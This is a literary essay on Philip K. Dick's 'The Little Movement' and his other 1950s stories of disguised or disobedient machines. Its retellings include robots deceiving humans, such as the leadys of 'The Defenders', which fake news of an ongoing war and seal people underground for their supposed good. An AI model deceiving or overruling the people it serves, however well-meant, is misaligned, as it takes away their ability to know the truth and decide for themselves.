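In 1952 many Americans feared infiltrators, hostile beings that get into a home or a group by passing for something harmless. SF Encyclopedia connects the popularity of stories about disguised aliens with the belief that communists looked like everybody else and were secretly preparing to subvert the country. Its *Cold War* entry includes Dick's "Impostor" (1953), about a robot that carries a bomb and doesn't know that it isn't human. In *Things Don't Like Me*, Strowa (2008) traces McCarthyism, the anti-communist hunt named after Senator Joseph McCarthy, through four of Dick's novels from the 1960s and argues that 1950s California shaped them deeply.

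These critics make their case from other works. Sawyer comes closer when he calls "The Little Movement" a fable about infiltration, but he doesn't connect it with communism. Still, their argument extends easily to the story. The soldiers enter homes in disguise, recruit the young and keep weapons hidden in an ordinary shop, where Bobby has to repeat a set sentence to collect them. They have a movement, a plan in phases and a theory about ruling and subject races. A reader in November 1952 would almost certainly have noticed the resemblance to a spy story.

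The story fits poorly as an allegory of communism, though. Such allegories are usually warnings to be vigilant, but human vigilance is no use here. The family never learns that it was in danger, and the defenders are as secretive as the invaders. The Movement is also nearly finished by the time the reader hears about it. Its talk of lords and races would suit fascists at least as well as communists. In his letters and notes on these stories, Dick mentions a dog, a fly and the pleasure of writing for Boucher, but not politics. The fear of infiltration was probably common around him, but little suggests that he set out to write about it.

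Strowa also links paranoia in Dick's novels to colonialism, particularly the coloniser's fear of being colonised in turn, and this part of his argument suits these stories better. In "Expendable", the man realises from the history the spider tells him that people are the invaders. My Lord likewise thinks of adults as a ruling race. It is wrong about a great deal, but adults do decide nearly everything for Bobby.

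## The soldiers among Dick's early hostile machines

### Are the soldiers machines?

Patricia Warrick and Martin H. Greenberg placed "The Little Movement" first in *Robots, Androids, and Mechanical Oddities*, their 1984 collection of Dick's stories about machines. Its position probably doesn't reflect how highly they rated it, because the fifteen stories run almost in order of publication and this is the earliest. Its inclusion is more surprising, because its machine is a clockwork toy and Dick remembered the story as a fantasy, yet they left out "Nanny", whose title character is undoubtedly a robot.

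Fans describe the soldiers differently. One page calls them tiny aliens shaped like toys. Another, headed *The Little Movement*, calls both sides sentient toys, which leaves open whether the soldiers are aliens.

The soldiers have mechanical bodies. They click and whirr, need winding with a key and send for spare parts. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Robots*, "robot" in science fiction usually means a manufactured machine that moves about and looks more or less human, and My Lord fits that description. But it has more in common with the clockwork dummies of the eighteenth century than with the robots in the magazines of 1952. The same entry treats those dummies as the first real machines in human form.

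My Lord also thinks about its own kind as a manufacturer would, planning new dies and machines to make larger Lords. Its hope of capturing "a second factory" suggests that the soldiers captured the first, though My Lord may just mean one more factory besides its own. If they did capture the first, it may once have been an ordinary toy works, and the loss of its human staff would explain why nobody knows how to run the broken machines. This reading doesn't explain who made the soldiers that captured it.

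The best evidence that the toys are aliens is that My Lord studies people as an outsider would. In the car it congratulates itself on working out from "certain signs" that adults are in control and therefore have money. A visitor from another planet might need to work that out, but so might a newly made toy. The story mentions no other planet or spaceship, and Dick was explicit when he wanted alien infiltrators, as in "Impostor" seven months later.

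Clockwork doesn't explain why the soldiers are alive, since Bobby's old toys have no springs and can still talk, plan and fight. Whatever gives the old toys minds may also give My Lord one, in which case the spring drives only its limbs and voice. In the car, My Lord lies on the back seat thinking happily with nobody winding it, although its spring may have had some tension left. Clockwork also puts the soldiers at a disadvantage, because the old toys never run down. The soldiers are machines in a story that otherwise follows the rules of a fairy tale, and "mechanical oddities" describes them better than "robots" or "androids".

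### Five stories that followed

SF Encyclopedia says that the atom bomb made science fiction more suspicious of technology after 1945, and that most robot stories of the 1950s involve some kind of conflict. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands ..." (1947), robots ordered to serve people and guard them from harm obey so literally that they are ready to drug or lobotomise anyone who is unhappy.

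Dick published five stories about dangerous or disobedient machines between 1953 and 1955 that can be compared with "The Little Movement". He wrote at least one of them before "The Little Movement" was published, since his agency received "Second Variety" on 3 October 1952.

| Story | Who made the machine | Whom it serves | How it hides | What it needs from people | Does it win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
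| "The Little Movement" (1952) | An unseen factory | The Movement | As a toy | Winding, errands and secrecy | No |
| "The Defenders" (1953) | Governments at war | Humanity, against its orders | Behind false news of a war | Belief in the war | Yes |
| "Second Variety" (1953) | The American side, then automatic factories | Its own kind | As a child, a wounded soldier or a refugee | Pity and trust | Yes |
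| "Impostor" (1953) | Aliens | The aliens | As a man, even from itself | Acceptance as that man | Yes |
| "Nanny" (1955) | Competing companies | Children by day, the companies at night | By fighting in the dark | Money for repairs and replacements | The companies do |
| "Autofac" (1955) | People, before a nuclear war | Customers who no longer want it | It doesn't | Nothing | Apparently |

My Lord is the only clear loser, and also the only one of these machines that can't get through a day without somebody's help.

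### Factories that need nobody

Dick soon imagined factories that, unlike the soldiers' own, could keep themselves running. *Second Variety* (Dick, 1953) describes a war that the Soviet Union has almost won when underground factories behind its lines start making "claws", metal spheres with spinning blades. The claws sense the warmth of living things and go for the throat. At first, technicians on the Moon improve the designs. Later, the factories repair the claws and invent new models themselves, and people stay away because the factories are too dangerous to approach. American troops wear a wrist tab whose radiation disables the claws, but the newest models have a lead lining that blocks it.

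The factories in "Autofac" have survived a nuclear war and still supply everything people could want. Barlow (1991) explains in *Victimized Victimizers* that the survivors would rather make things for themselves, but can't switch the factories off. As metals grow scarce, they trick the factories into competing for them, and the competition becomes a war that seems to destroy every factory. Then one factory starts scattering tiny seeds that will grow into new factories. In "The Little Movement", My Lord fears that its side will lose because its soldiers are too small, but the factories in "Autofac" survive by producing something even smaller than those soldiers.

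Barlow argues that the machines in "Second Variety" and "The Defenders" deserve neither blame nor credit, because people made them and are responsible for what they do. This is reasonable where the makers are known, but it doesn't help much with "The Little Movement", where nobody knows who made the soldiers and My Lord has ambitions of its own.

### Nannies

My Lord promises Bobby that it will be a sort of private teacher. In "Nanny", Dick gives a similar job to a green metal sphere on treads. Nanny wakes the Fields children, Jean and a different Bobby, watches them eat breakfast, takes them to school and drags them home from their games in time for dinner. She pushes away a bully and tips a drunk into the gutter when he starts talking to Jean. The children cry constantly when she goes in for repair. The soldiers have to trick their way into a child's life, but parents pay a good deal for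 a Nanny, and Mrs. Fields marvels that anyone ever grew up without one.

This Nanny also acts in secret, slipping out at night to the back yard, where a larger blue Nanny with a steel jaw breaks through the fence. The two machines fight silently in the wet grass, and the green one feels "a fierce joy". The family sleeps through it, just as Bobby's family misses the fight in his bedroom.

The similarity is misleading because the Nannies aren't defending anyone. When Mr. Fields takes his damaged Nanny to be repaired, the repairman, unsurprised, guesses which competitor's model did it, mentions that his own company has an equivalent, and advises a trade-in. Barlow describes this as built-in obsolescence. The companies have designed the Nannies to destroy one another, so families have to keep buying stronger ones. Mr. Fields sees this and insists on a repair, but his children love Nanny and he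 believes they need her, which gives the companies a strong hold over him.

Barlow also discusses "Progeny", in which robots that look human bring up all children, and no human may touch a child before the age of nine. People accept this because they think parents would make their children neurotic. After meeting his father, one boy tells his robot doctor that the man smelled like the laboratory animals, and the two share a private smile. My Lord wants to use children against adults, while the adults in "Progeny" have let machines separate them from their children without resisting.

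### The boy with the teddy bear

In "Second Variety", Major Hendricks, an American officer, sets out to meet the Russians, who have asked for talks. In the ruins he finds a thin boy in a ragged sweater, clutching a teddy bear. The boy looks about eight, but he says that he is thirteen, that his name is David Edward Derring, and that his parents died six years ago. Hendricks gives him some cans of food and tells him to go back. David says he wants to come with him, and Hendricks gives in.

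David won't eat, his face never changes, and he says he has been waiting "to catch things". Hendricks explains this away, thinking that radiation must have stunted the boy, that he may be a mutant who needs special food, and that all the surviving children are like this. Then two soldiers from the Russian lines shoot David, and wheels and springs roll out of him.

The soldiers explain that the claws' factories have begun to imitate people. A David follows a man home to his bunker, then lets in hundreds more. "Soldiers are suckers for children," says Klaus, one of the soldiers, who remembers trying to feed the Davids.

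My Lord, a machine shaped like a soldier, uses a boy by relying on a child's habit of obeying. David, in "Second Variety," is a machine shaped like a boy, and he uses soldiers by relying on adults' habit of looking after children. David has the easier job because he needs only one act of kindness, with no threats or promises of secrecy. My Lord questions Bobby about the adults in his house, whereas Hendricks questions David about how many people live in his settlement and gets no useful answer. Unlike the bear in "The Little Movement," the teddy bear in "Second Variety" is on the machines' side. Outside the American bunker that the machines have captured, another David lets go of his bear and it bounds across the ground at Hendricks.

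Anthony Boucher, who bought "The Little Movement", had a long-standing interest in the shape of robots. According to SF Encyclopedia, he published two stories in 1943 in favour of robots built to suit their work, because a human shape is seldom the most useful. In "Second Variety", however, the human shape is useful because it gets the machines into the bunkers.

The third survivor, a young woman called Tasso, turns out to be the second variety of the title. Klaus has shot the other soldier, Rudi, claiming that he was a claw, but Rudi's remains are flesh and bone. Tasso later wins Hendricks's trust by shooting Klaus, who is exposed as a machine when gears fly out. She has also dragged Hendricks away from a battle, because only he can open a hidden one-seat rocket and tell her how to find the Moon Base, where the American governments have taken refuge.

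Hendricks tries to take the seat himself, but he is injured and Tasso knocks him down. He then gives her the directions because she promises to send help. Like My Lord, Tasso needs a human to do something she can't do herself. Her lie is better than My Lord's because it offers Hendricks something he badly wants and the danger she warns him about is real, while My Lord can only promise Bobby a few toys.

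Barlow says that more Tassos and Klauses then appear and start fighting one another. In the story, Hendricks sees three Davids, a Wounded Soldier and a line of identical Tassos, all coming for him. The only sign of conflict among them is the bomb each Tasso carries, which a factory designed to destroy the other varieties. The bomb weakens Tasso's earlier remark that the claws are just doing what the Americans designed them to do, because the Americans built them to hunt people, not to fight each other.

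The characters also argue about whether the claws are alive. Hendricks thinks they are, for any practical purpose, and wonders whether they are the species that will replace mankind. Rudi insists that they are just machines with a job. Klaus, who is himself a machine in disguise, has already called them inflexible machines with one purpose. Dick later said that his "grand theme", who is human and who only appears to be, emerges most fully in this story. The Vanderbilt University Libraries exhibition note *Second Variety* calls the story a cautionary tale about autonomous drones, AI warfare and unchecked machine evolution.

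The robot in "Impostor" is even harder to detect, because it doesn't know that it is one. In Barlow's summary, the authorities arrest Spence Olham because they believe he is a bomb that aliens have sent to Earth. He escapes and tries to prove them wrong. When he finds the real Olham's body in the wreck of the alien ship, he begins to say who he must be, and those words set off the bomb. Barlow points out that readers take his side and find his captors callous. Unlike My Lord, Olham isn't pretending, and his attempt to clear his name leads to the explosion.

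### Well-meaning disguises

Dick looked back on his robots that pass for human, usually for a sinister purpose, in *The Android and The Human*, a speech he gave at a Vancouver science fiction convention in March 1972. He supposed he had assumed that a construct with a decent purpose "would not need to so disguise itself". He added that the theme now seemed obsolete to him, because machines were already human in many deep ways.

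The assumption fits "Second Variety" and "Impostor", but Dick had already written about well-meaning robots that deceive people. In "The Defenders", the human race lives underground and makes weapons for a nuclear war, while robots called leadys do the fighting on the surface. After eight years Franks, an American security officer, notices that a leady fresh from the battlefield isn't radioactive, and he leads a party up. The leadys warn the men that their suits will protect them for only fifty minutes and try to send them back down. The men refuse, and at dawn they see trees and farmhouses and hear a rooster crow.

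The leadys stopped the war as soon as the people had gone. They decided that it had no purpose, except perhaps to turn outward a hatred that would otherwise tear societies apart. They also decided that people would have to keep believing the war was going on until the hatred wore out. They have been destroying the weapons as fast as they arrive. They have also repaired San Francisco, but the photographs they take for the news show a tabletop model of the city in ruins.

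The leadys don't strictly contradict Dick's remark, because he was talking about constructs that look human, and the leadys run on treads and look like machines. They do show that a good purpose may need some kind of disguise. They think people would restart the war if they knew the truth, and Franks soon proposes doing so, since he assumes the Soviets are still fooled. But the leadys have already sealed the tunnel. Some of Franks's soldiers have wandered outside to look at the valley, so he may have been less typical than the leadys feared.

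The leadys' kindness also harms people. For eight years people have worked in underground factories and eaten synthetic food, making weapons that are then scrapped. One wife says they are dying slowly, "like vermin in the ground". Williamson's robots are also sure they know what is good for people, but the leadys at least intend to give the world back.

Teddo is a better counterexample, if a stuffed bear counts as a construct. He needs his disguise, because My Lord would hardly have discussed its plans in front of an enemy. Dick's assumption doesn't allow for a well-meaning construct that has someone to hide from. It makes more sense if it covers only what the toys hide from Bobby. My Lord hides its purpose from him because he might refuse to help, but he would probably be delighted to learn that Teddo was on his side.

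Later in the speech, Dick warns against crediting machines with motives. A pistol's purpose is to fire a bullet, he says, but it doesn't want to. My Lord hopes, worries and gloats, so by that standard it is barely a machine. Dick also uses "android" for a person whom others have made into a means to their own ends, with or without his knowledge. This requires obedience and, above all, predictability. My Lord counts on both from Bobby, so in this sense the boy, rather than the toy, is the android.

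In 1972, Dick put his hope in teenagers who couldn't be relied on to obey, and he admired small offences such as hiding four friends in the trunk to get them into a drive-in without paying. Bobby isn't nearly that bold. One look at the soldier on the dresser makes him put Teddo back in the closet.
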